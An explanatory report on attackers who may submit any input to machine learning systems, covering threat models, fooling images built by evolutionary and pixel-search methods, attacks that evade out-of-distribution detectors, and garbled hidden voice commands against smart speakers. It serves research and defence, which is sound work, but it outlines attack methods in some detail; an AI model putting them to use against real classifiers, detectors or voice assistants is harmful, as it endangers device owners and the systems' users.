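# Unconstrained Attackers in Adversarial Machine Learning: When an Attacker Can Submit Any Input

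## What an attacker is allowed to feed a model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. Most of its examples involve classifiers, programs that take an input, such as a photograph, a recording or an email, and return one label from a fixed list: panda or gibbon, spam or legitimate mail, the phone's owner or somebody else. Engineers train a classifier on labelled examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They adjust the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the right labels, becomes small. Then they measure accuracy on a test set, which contains fresh examples from the same source.

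Much of the early research used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, so the classifier receives 784 numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a digit from 0 to 9. High test accuracy is good evidence that the classifier will work on more handwritten digits from the same source, but hardly any evidence about how it will handle the other possible inputs, nearly all of which look like television static. An attacker has no reason to submit only the kind of input a model was tested on. According to OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), machine learning models in general usually work very well, but only on a very small part of all the inputs they might meet.

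The attacks that made the subject famous still stayed close to an original image. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a neural network classified correctly and added changes too faint for a person to notice, which led the network to return labels they had chosen. In one set, it labelled every altered image an ostrich. They called such inputs adversarial examples. The best-known one is a photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). The network labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence, but after they added a faint pattern, multiplied by 0.007, it returned "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. HdM Stuttgart's *Adversarial machine learning and its dangers* reproduces the picture and these figures.

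Researchers have never agreed on whether an adversarial example must be a small change to a natural input. A recent paper on testing defences, *SDM* (2026), still defines it as a misclassified input within a fixed distance of a natural one. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow reports that he coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, and he now prefers a wider meaning: any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. His phone photo of an apple in a mesh bag meets this definition because he looked for an unusual setting that would fool the model.

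Official documents differ in the same way. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes evasion attacks in its taxonomy as modifications of a test sample that leave it similar to the original, so the attacker has to start from an existing sample. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, refers to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", without requiring a starting sample or limiting the size of the change. The Act's wording fits real cases better, including some that NIST lists. One is the more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity service ID.me in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else, and a mask can hardly be called a small modification of an existing sample.

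A researcher who claims that a defence works has to specify a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that attack success rates under different threat models are not comparable, because they measure different risks. The most important part of the threat model here is the action space, the set of inputs the attacker may submit.

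### Five action spaces

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) gives the most useful classification of attackers' action spaces, dividing them into five types.

The narrowest option allows only indistinguishable perturbations. The attacker receives an item drawn at random from the ordinary data and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect, as in the panda example. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable, and found none. Subtlety often helps attackers by giving them deniability or delaying discovery, but an attacker who cannot manage it will use something cruder.

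*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attacker who posts harmless, invisibly altered pictures on public websites. When other people copy these pictures into their requests to an AI service, the service's guard model flags the pictures as unsafe and the service refuses the requests. The alteration has to be invisible, or people would stop sharing the pictures. This looks like a fair answer to the 2018 challenge, except that the attacker isn't given a particular picture to alter and could use any harmless image that people like to share.

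With a content-preserving perturbation, the attacker must start from a given item but may change it as much as they like, as long as it still shows or says the same thing. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares streams with the original. They can crop the picture, add a wide border or re-film a television screen. Viewers notice these changes but do not mind as long as they can follow the fight.

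An attacker can create a non-suspicious input from scratch instead of modifying an existing one, but it must seem real to a person who encounters it. For example, the soundtrack of a television advertisement could make a voice assistant place an order while a family is sitting in the room. The family members are observers, this report's term for people who see or hear the input and could stop the attack.

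Spam is a content-constrained input. A spam message need not resemble any earlier message, but it has to deliver its advertisement. Spammers have long evaded filters by putting their text in images made from scratch. Malware is also content-constrained because it has to work, but human perception may not matter at all.

In the last case, the input is unconstrained. The attacker can submit anything, with no set starting point, no content to deliver and no need for the input to look or sound normal. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition. The thief can show the camera a printed photograph, a mask or a pattern that doesn't resemble any real object, and the attack succeeds if the phone unlocks.

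The order from narrow to wide is only approximate, because an input can preserve content and still look suspicious, like a re-filmed boxing match, or seem authentic without preserving any content, like a convincing fake voicemail. But the unconstrained space contains all the others, so an unconstrained attacker can always copy a weaker one. Gilmer and colleagues use this to check published results. If a paper reports that a defence does better against a stronger attacker than a weaker one, which they call hardness inversion, its evaluation probably used a poor attack.

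Circumstances can also move an attack from one category to another. Suppose a group of banned people want to get past face recognition cameras at an entrance patrolled by guards. Their disguises have to look to the guards like real, mostly uncovered faces. If there were no guards, the same attack would be unconstrained.

### Goal, knowledge, order of play and physical means

Other facts about an attacker are easy to confuse with the action space, and a threat model should state them separately.

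Attackers differ in their goals. An untargeted attacker accepts any mistake, while a targeted attacker needs a particular output. In Goodfellow's example, an intruder at a secure site has to be identified by the camera as someone with access, not just as the wrong person. Unconstrained attackers nearly always have a target of this kind, because a mistake is a departure from the right label, and an input that wasn't made by altering a labeled example may have no right label. Television static, for example, is not a picture of a 3 or a 7, so neither label would be right.

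What an attacker knows about a model is separate from which inputs they may submit. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's internals, while in a black-box attack they can only submit inputs and see outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for the range in between. A thief who knows nothing about a phone's software is a black-box attacker, but is still unconstrained because they can submit any input. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black-box" inconsistently, and wants them to specify whether the attacker may send trial inputs and whether the replies include probabilities or just the top label. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography, under which defenders should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and defenders may keep secret only something small and easily replaced, such as a key.

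The attack on robots in *TAPDreamer* (2026) shows that an attacker's goal, access to the model and action space are separate properties. The attacker wants a robot to fail at its tasks, so the goal is untargeted. The attacker has the full weights of the part of the system that processes camera images, but no access to the parts that predict and act. The action space is one fixed patch of the robot's view, where the attacker can put any pixels but can't change anything outside it. Real action spaces like this one do not always fit neatly under one of the five headings.

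The outcome also depends on who commits first. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can collect samples of the attack, train on them and usually win. If the defender commits first, the attacker can study the finished model and adapt. Goodfellow gives this as the main reason the problem remains unsolved. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves and a follower responds. The defender is the leader in both the white-box and the black-box setting. Many contests also last more than one round. An attacker who has found one input that the model gets wrong can submit it again every day, and the maker of a spam filter can retrain after each new wave of spam.

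An attacker may also be limited to physical means. The phone thief cannot write numbers into the camera's memory and has to hold up something made of paper, silicone or glass. This limits which inputs the thief can produce in practice, but it doesn't require the thief to start from a particular input. Gilmer and colleagues note that a person in disguise could be said to start from their own undisguised face, but that this would matter only if the defender had seen that face first.

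### The two attacks in symbols

Write $f$ for the classifier, $X$ for the set of all possible inputs (for MNIST, every list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1), $L$ for the loss and $D$ for the data distribution, the source of ordinary inputs. In the bounded attack an input $x$ with its right label $y$ arrives from $D$. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ and looks for the worst one within a fixed limit $\epsilon$:

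$$\delta_{adv} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

The bars stand for the size of the change. In image work researchers most often use the max norm, the largest change to any single pixel. The points within reach form what mathematicians call a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$, although under the max norm it has the shape of a box. The usual score is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(x+\delta_{adv}) \ne y\}\right]$$

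This is the share of ordinary inputs for which the attack found an error within the ball. Gilmer and colleagues stress that it is an average over the data and guarantees nothing about the worst case. Nobody can compute this average exactly for large models, because finding the true maximum is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known. Researchers therefore rely on approximate searches, and a better search may find errors that the first one missed.

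The quickest such search takes one step. Goodfellow and colleagues call it the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss, and the method moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction. This works because small changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$. With 784 pixels and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the shift is 196 times the average weight, though no pixel moves more than a quarter of its range. Against a simple MNIST classifier, this single step produced an error rate of 99.9%.

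The unconstrained attack needs less notation, and one can get to it by deleting things. Szegedy and colleagues originally posed their problem as follows: find the smallest change $r$ such that $f(x+r) = t$, where $t$ is the label the attacker wants and $x+r$ is still a valid image. Now drop the word "smallest". Nothing ties $x+r$ to $x$ any longer, since with a free choice of $r$ it can be any image at all, and the problem becomes

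$$\text{find } x' \in X \text{ such that } f(x') = t$$

The definition of an unconstrained attacker does not involve $x$, $y$, $\epsilon$ or $D$. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj et al., 2019) describes a threat model as a function from an image to the set of images the attacker may replace it with. For the unconstrained attacker, that function returns all of $X$ for every image.

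Losing $D$ changes how a defence is measured. Against a bounded attack, the result is a percentage, and a defence that holds on 95 of every 100 test images has a respectable score. An unconstrained attacker has no batch of images to average over and needs only one working $x'$, which can be reused. The natural measure is therefore how much effort it takes to find one.

Non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs fit the same pattern, except that $x'$ must come from a smaller set $S$ within $X$, such as the sounds a listener would take for normal or the messages that carry a given advertisement. $S$ does not depend on any $x$ either. For most such sets, nobody can write down a test of membership, which partly explains why the version with a formula attracted so much more work.

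### How much of the input space the bounded attack covers

According to Jordan and colleagues, the customary limit for MNIST is $\epsilon = 0.3$. Each pixel may then go up or down by 0.3, so it can take values in at most 0.6 of its full range of 1. The pixels vary independently, and the ball's share of the whole input space is therefore at most

$$0.6^{784} \approx 10^{-174}$$

If each MNIST pixel can change by up to 0.3 in either direction, the ball of allowed inputs around an image fills at most $0.6^{784}$, or about $10^{-174}$, of the input space. The actual share is closer to $0.3^{784}$, or $10^{-410}$, because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1 and can move in only one direction. Even at the larger figure, balls around all 60,000 training images would together fill less than $10^{-169}$ of the space. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, the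 customary limit is 8/255, and a single ball fills at most about $10^{-3694}$ of the space.

So even a perfect bounded evaluation covers almost none of the inputs an unconstrained attacker may send. Researchers accept this because a point close to a labelled image can safely be given the same label. In their main text, Gilmer and colleagues argue roughly that the danger lies in the rest of the input space, and that a model with errors in a larger volume of that space must be easier to attack. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed and explained his objection in a subsection of the same paper.

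He argues that the volume errors occupy usually doesn't matter, and cites the fast gradient sign method as evidence. The method produces exactly one altered point for each image. A finite set of points has zero volume, yet most undefended models get nearly all of these points wrong, and an attacker can find them directly. In his view, security depends on whether errors are easy to find, whether different models share them and whether they can be repeated.

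A toy case illustrates the objection. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) takes up a comparison with the rational numbers that Szegedy and colleagues had made in passing. In this case, a classifier sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. Its test accuracy is perfect because numbers drawn at random are almost never rational. Yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any number, and anyone who knows that the classifier fails on them can name one.

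Real networks behave a little like this. Szegedy and colleagues got one of their MNIST networks to misclassify every training image with tailored changes that averaged about 0.065 per pixel. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors in that network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of images.

Goodfellow's objection seems right, and it shows that the figure of $10^{-174}$ measures how little the bounded test covers, not how dangerous the rest is. A region's volume is the chance that a blind guess lands in it. If all guesses are blind, as with a well-chosen password, the expected number of guesses is one divided by the volume, so a tiny volume means safety. But if each guess gives a hint about the next, or a gradient points the way, volume no longer predicts much about how many guesses an attacker needs.

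### Existence and search

In the bounded attack, there may be no adversarial example around a particular $x$ if $\epsilon$ is small enough, and a defender can hope to prove that there is none.

When an unconstrained attacker wants a specific output $t$, an input that produces it trivially exists. The owner's face unlocks a phone, and a plain spoken command opens a door if the house has a voice assistant wired to the lock. Training can't remove all such inputs without making the system useless to anyone who wants $t$. Security therefore has to come from somewhere else, and the phone and the door illustrate two different sources of it.

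The security of a phone's face unlock depends on how much time, money and how many attempts someone without the owner's face needs to find an input that passes. Defenders sometimes make this search harder without fixing any of the model's errors. OpenAI describes a thought experiment in which a model stops reporting probabilities and returns only its top label. The attacker then has "fewer clues" about how to change an image, but the model still misclassifies every image it misclassified before. Attackers usually get around this by training a substitute model to imitate the original, using the substitute's gradient to find inputs it misclassifies, and trying those inputs on the original, which very often misclassifies them too.

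An attacker can find an input that fools a model in very few queries. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest MNIST defence of 2018 by drawing a line at a random angle across each digit, and needed a median of six queries to cause an error, with no access to the model's weights. Both figures concern attackers who start from a given image, so they do not apply directly to a thief with a phone. They suggest, however, that limiting the number of attempts may protect a system better than making the model somewhat more accurate. For example, a social media site can make search much harder by banning users after their first forbidden upload.

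Attackers outside the laboratory also tend to use simple methods. NIST summarises a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that thieves use to collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation.

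The voice-controlled door is different because everybody knows the words, so the attacker doesn't have to search for an input. If a speech recogniser correctly transcribes "open the door", it has made no error. The system lacks authorisation, a check on whether the speaker has the right to give that order. Without that check, a more accurate recogniser would open the door more reliably for a burglar. Gilmer and colleagues write that if an attacker has an easier route to the goal that needs no labelling error, the adversarial example game may be missing something important about that system's security.

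One can place any particular attack by asking four questions about it.

1. Is there a starting point? If somebody else supplies the item and the attacker can only alter it, the distance from the original may mean something. If the attacker builds the input, there is nothing to measure from.
2. Must the input carry content? A spammer has to deliver an advertisement and a malware author has to deliver a program that runs, and either requirement rules out most of the input space even when nobody is looking.
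3. Is anyone observing? The attacker has to worry about appearances when a person nearby could step in. In an empty room, or with a stolen phone on the thief's own kitchen table, appearances are irrelevant.
4. Does success depend on what the input was? As Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, observe, replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, because "dog" is then the right answer. The stolen phone either opens or stays shut, and for the thief it makes no difference what was in front of the camera. The same goes for a rule that a chatbot must never give a certain kind of answer, whatever the prompt.

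## Images that look like nothing and are classified with confidence

A thief with a stolen phone could show its camera a pattern that resembles no real object. A year after the first adversarial examples, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, found such patterns for deep networks, the many-layered models that now dominate image recognition. They built "fooling images" from scratch that a network labelled with more than 99% confidence, although people saw only static or stripes. They had hoped their method would produce recognisable pictures.

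They attacked two networks. LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, misclassified 0.94% of its test images. AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and its top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of test images, which was near the best of its time. For any image, each network returns a confidence for every class, and the confidences add up to 1.

### Building an image from scratch

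The main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of candidates and keeps those that score best. Here the candidates were images, and the score was the network's confidence. At each step the program picked an image, altered it at random and ran the network on the result. If the network gave the new image a higher confidence for some class than it had given any earlier image, the program kept the new image as the best for that class. One run could search for images for all 1,000 classes at once. The attack was black-box because it used only the network's outputs.

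"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" evolved images using two encodings. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and mutate independently, so the results look like static. The other encoding is a compositional pattern-producing network, a small formula that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Evolution alters the formula instead of the pixels. A sine function in the formula produces repeating bands and a bell curve produces mirror symmetry, so these images have regular patterns. Users of the website PicBreeder had already bred recognisable pictures with this encoding.

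Both encodings fooled LeNet quickly, with a median confidence of 99.99% after 200 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, the direct encoding reached a median of only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. Many of them contained fragments of the target, such as red stitching on white for "baseball". When the researchers erased some of the repeated fragments, the confidence often dropped a little, which suggests that the network responds more to local details than to overall shape.

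Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent, a white-box method. They started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, computed whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase confidence in the chosen class, changed the pixels accordingly, and repeated this until the confidence reached 99.99%. The fast gradient sign method uses the same kind of calculation but takes a single step of limited size away from the right label, whereas Nguyen and colleagues set no limit on how much the image could change.

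AlexNet's resistance to static turned out to be mostly a matter of patience. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the direct attack with the original budget of about 8,000 queries per class and got a median of 25.89%. With 50,000 queries they got 99.91%. They also attacked two later networks, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, and added an even simpler method of their own, called SPOOF. It starts from a black image, sets one colour value of one random pixel to a random number, keeps the change if the confidence rises, and repeats. These are the median confidences after 50,000 queries per class:

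| Network | Evolved patterns | Evolved static | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.15% | 99.91% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.82% | 79.51% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 92.41% | 99.49% | 99.61% |

The SPOOF images are almost entirely black, with less than 4% of their pixels changed. On ResNet-50, SPOOF's mean confidence was only 79.53% because it reached only low confidence for some classes, which the medians don't show. On ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.41%, so hardly any class had low confidence.

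### Retraining with an extra class

An obvious remedy is to add a class for fooling images and train the network to put them there. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on both datasets, using the patterned images. It didn't help on MNIST. After 15 cycles of attacking and retraining, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and the evolutionary algorithm still found new ones that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

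When a new ImageNet network was trained with 9,000 fooling images in a 1,001st class, the median confidence that evolved images could reach fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the network had learned to recognise the style of the pattern generator rather than to detect that an image shows nothing. Given 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, which uses the same kind of generator, it put 45 of them in the new class.

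After Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, the same patterned attack still reached 83.97% on AlexNet, down from 90.81%. The frozen layers probably explain much of the difference from the 2014 result. Retraining did stop evolved static on ResNet-50, where the median dropped from 79.51% to 2.60%. But switching to SPOOF and searching for longer, with 150,000 queries, still produced 99.72% on a retrained ResNet-50.

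### Why confidence is high far from the data

A classifier assigns a class to every possible input. Training settles the labels near the training examples, but the boundaries between classes extend into regions with no examples. Nguyen and colleagues attribute these confident classifications to the networks learning the probability of a label given an image, but not the probability of the image itself. An image can therefore lie deep inside the "lion" region, far from any boundary, without resembling a lion.

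The formula for confidence makes this worse. A network first computes a score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into confidences. With two classes and scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the confidence in the first is

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}$$

Confidence depends only on the gap between the scores. For example, a toy classifier might take a pair of numbers as input and use those two numbers as its scores. The input (0.6, 0.1) has a gap of 0.5 and gets a confidence of 62%. Doubling the input doubles the gap and raises the confidence to 73%. Multiplying the original input by 10 gives 99.3%, and multiplying it by 20 gives 99.995%. If all the training data lay between 0 and 1, the last input, (12, 2), would be the farthest from that data and would still get the highest confidence.

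Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in a large family of real networks. A ReLU network replaces negative intermediate values with zero. Each of its units is therefore either off or passes its value on unchanged, and for any fixed pattern of on and off the scores are a linear function of the input plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions, each of them convex. Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line, which cannot leave a convex region and come back, so from some distance on it stays in a single region. There the score of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ holds the weights for that class and $a_k$ is the constant. The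 class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls steadily ahead of the rest, and its confidence approaches certainty:

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r} e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

This holds for almost every $x$, as long as no two classes have identical weights in the same region.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. To test how much this matters, they scaled up random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. They then clipped the scaled noise back to the permitted range. On each of four datasets, the network still classified at least 98.7% of the clipped images with more than 95% confidence.

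The same paper includes a proof that radial basis function networks behave differently. Their scores fade with distance from the training examples, so far away they approach an even split between the classes. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) covers layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network to a standard size. It proves that a single such step keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far away the input is. A bounded output can still be confident, since a gap of 10 between scores is enough for 99.995%. ViT-B/16 uses layer normalisation throughout, and it was the easiest of Gupta and colleagues' three networks to fool.

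### Detectors, and attackers who plan for them

Accuracy cannot measure this failure because static has no correct label. Unconstrained images that clearly show one thing do have a correct label, and a later public contest used those. On static, the network should have low confidence, or there should be an abstention, where the model declines to answer or the system falls back on another check.

Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise and penalised the network for being confident about it. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average confidence on fresh noise to 10%, an even split across the ten classes. But searching near each noise image, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, raised the average to 98.5%. When they also ran that search during training, the figure fell to 11.2%, and accuracy on ordinary images did not suffer. However, the resulting network was still 76.4%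 confident, on average, about photographs from CIFAR-100, a dataset with different classes. A network with ordinary training was equally confident about them.

Most later work adds a separate detector for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs from a different source than the training data. The detector scores how unusual each input is, and the system declines to classify any input that scores above a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that the system wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary inputs.

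The simplest such score is low confidence, which fails badly against attacks that raise confidence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measures how often a detector ranks a random attacked image as stranger than a random clean one, where guessing would give 50%. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the confidence score did this only 2.3% of the time, so it almost always ranked the attacked image as more normal than the clean one.

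More elaborate scores do better until the attacker takes them into account. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) compared 15 existing detectors with their own on four ImageNet networks. Against ten attacks that ignored the detector, the average rankings ran from 47% to 72%, and their detector was the best on every network. They then gave an attacker full knowledge of their detector and had it seek both a wrong label and a low strangeness score. With changes of at most 4/255, between 86% and 99% of images were misclassified and undetected. On one network, the attack that ignored the detector had achieved this for only 16%.

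Training a detector on such attacks helps somewhat. In *Learning to Verify* (2026), it cut the success rate of attacks aimed at the detector from 99.8% to 53.8%. An attacker who needs only one image and can keep trying would still succeed in about two attempts on average. *HALO* (2025) shows, on a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs, that hardening the classifier alone leaves the detector vulnerable, and that training has to include attacks on both normal and outlying examples.

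All these tests of detectors limit how much an attacker can change an input, as do those in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026). An unconstrained attacker can use any bounded attack, so a detector that fails these tests is also vulnerable to an unconstrained attacker. Passing them doesn't show that a detector is safe from such an attacker, because nobody has tested the detectors on the rest of the input space.

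*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) comes closer to the unconstrained case by reversing the bounded attack. The altered image must be at least a set distance from the original, and the network must still give it the original label. At the largest distance on CIFAR-10, volunteers recognised 8% of the images and chose "cannot tell" for 83%, though these figures come from only 12 judgements. The network kept the original label every time, with about 100% confidence. Borji scores answers against the original label, so the network's accuracy is perfect on images that people mostly could not recognise.

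Detectors based on confidence flagged none of these images. A detector that measures how far the model's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training data flagged all of them. Borji then made the attack minimise that distance as well, and detection fell to 0% while the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. The attack worked equally well against a detector fitted to different data, so the attacker only has to know what kind of detector is in use.

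### When such an image is a threat

Anyone who wants an image classifier to return "lion" can upload a photograph of a lion. A fooling image is useful only if the attacker cannot get hold of the real thing, such as the face of a phone's owner, or wants a machine to register something that people don't see. People who look at the image can also tell that it doesn't show what the classifier reports, so it is a threat only where a machine acts on it without a person checking.

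Nguyen and colleagues suggest a security camera with face recognition as a target, and worry that bystanders might not realise that someone is attacking it. This seems only half right, because a guard may not know what a sheet of coloured static is for but will probably still approach somebody who holds one up to a scanner. The paper's other example is a web page with a background pattern that makes a search engine misjudge the page's topic. This attacker wants visitors, so the page has to look normal and the input is no longer unconstrained.

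Image search is a less clear-cut case. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Each attack image scores highly for many unrelated captions, although people find it unrecognisable or irrelevant. A search service built on CLIP could rank such an image near the top for all those queries before any person sees it. Users would then scroll past it, which is enough for a vandal but of little use to an advertiser, who needs the image to carry a message.

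Even with nobody watching, a thief lacks some advantages that the laboratory attacks had. The programs fed exact pixel values to the network and read back exact confidences thousands of times. SPOOF needed 13,700 queries to bring ViT-B/16 to a median confidence of 95%. A thief trying to open a lock learns only whether it has opened. The thief could instead evolve images on a different network and hope that they also fool the one in the lock. When Nguyen and colleagues tried this between AlexNet and another design, GoogLeNet, the second network gave the same label to about one image in five. Those images were digital files, and a printed pattern would also have to work when seen through a camera. Nonsense sounds must similarly still work after passing through the air to a smart speaker.

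## Smart speakers that obey any voice

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones and a voice assistant, a program that carries out spoken requests. Amazon's Echo runs Alexa, and Google Home runs Google Assistant. Owners use these assistants to play music and check the weather, but also to place orders, switch off cameras and unlock cars. The microphones pick up any sound that reaches them, so anyone who can make a noise in the room can submit an input.

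### From sound to action

The microphone converts sound into a voltage, and an amplifier strengthens it. A filter then removes frequencies above about 20 kHz, the upper limit of human hearing, and a converter turns the rest into numbers. The assistant stays dormant until it detects a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google". According to Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, the device then passes the words that follow to a speech service, carries out the command and gives some feedback.

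The speech service cuts the recording into slices of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each slice to a short list of numbers, called features, that describe its dominant frequencies. An acoustic model estimates which phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, would produce those features. A language model ranks words that often follow one another higher, so "turn on the light" ranks above "turn on the flight". Another program then determines what the speaker wants.

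None of these steps depends on who is speaking. In 2015, according to *Cocaine Noodles*, Siri and Google Now did not distinguish their owners from strangers. Some products have since added speaker verification, which compares a voice with samples the owner recorded during set-up. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Siri and Bixby checked the voice that spoke the wake word. Alexa woke for anybody and checked the speaker only for certain private operations, such as email and online purchases.

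Wake words are public, and similar-sounding phrases can also work. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* that "Are you serious?" and "a series of" have activated Siri. Wang and colleagues found made-up wake words using an evolutionary search, the kind of method that produced the fooling images. "Ileqsar" woke an Echo and "hey sirr e" woke Siri on every attempt, although people might well mistake either for the real wake word.

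### Ordinary speech from a television

The simplest attack is to play a spoken command near the device, and television has done this by accident. In June 2014 an actor in an Xbox advertisement said "Xbox on", which switched on consoles in viewers' homes. In January 2017 a news anchor talked about a six-year-old girl who had ordered a $162 dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through Alexa. According to PhoneArena's *Burger King ad tries to get your Google Home to list the*, several viewers' speakers then started to order the same things, though they may not have completed any purchases.

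In a 15-second Burger King advertisement that first aired on 12 April 2017, an actor used the wake phrase to ask, "Okay, Google. What is the Whopper burger?" Google Home speakers and some Android phones responded by reading out the burger's Wikipedia entry. The Christian Science Monitor's *Burger King launches TV ad that triggers Google Home* calls it probably the first advertisement to trigger such devices intentionally. Pranksters soon rewrote the entry, and IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices* lists "toenails" and "cyanide" among the ingredients they added.

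Google stopped the advertisement from working the same day. According to Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017), Google had apparently registered the sound clip, since the speakers ignored the recording but still answered a person who asked the same question. Google already did this for its own commercials. Google had the advantage of responding after Burger King had committed to one recording and broadcast it nationwide. This kind of block doesn't work against a recording Google has never received, such as one an attacker plays in a single house.

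Roberts (2017) concluded in *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home* that no law seemed to prevent other companies from copying the stunt. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Roberts that his group had warned the Federal Trade Commission about the flaw that lets people other than the owner activate the device. The agency had declined to open an investigation.

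In all these incidents, as with the voice-controlled door, the devices recognised the words correctly. The attackers (a loose term for the news anchor) did not have to search for an input that would work.

### Commands that people cannot understand

People may object if they hear a television order something through their smart speaker, so an attacker might prefer a sound that the assistant accepts as a command but people dismiss as noise. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) define the task as finding a sound that the recogniser transcribes as the chosen text but that people would not recognise as speech. This task differs from the unconstrained problem only in excluding recognisable speech.

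The black-box method begins with a command from a speech synthesiser. A program reduces the command to features and turns them back into sound, with some added noise. This process keeps what a recogniser uses but removes much of what people rely on. The attacker plays the result to the recogniser and to a person, then keeps more detail in the next version if the recogniser fails, or less if the person understands. The attacker does all this in advance, so the victim hears only the finished command.

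Carlini and colleagues played three such commands to two phones from three metres away, over recorded noise from places such as a casino and a shopping mall. The phones recognized 85% of the plain versions and 60% of the garbled ones, while paid listeners understood 81% and 41%. The listeners could replay the clips and earned a bonus for each correct answer, so someone who heard a command unexpectedly at home would probably do worse.

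Results varied widely between commands. Phones understood the garbled "OK Google" 95% of the time, while people understood it 22% of the time. For "turn on airplane mode", phones succeeded 45% of the time and people 24%. The attack failed for "Call 911", because people understood the garbled version 94% of the time, more often than the plain one, and phones only 40%. The researchers had thought that clip was unintelligible when they chose it, and they suggest that an attacker should have strangers judge each candidate over several rounds. The attack also had a short range, with phones detecting no speech from more than 3.5 metres away.

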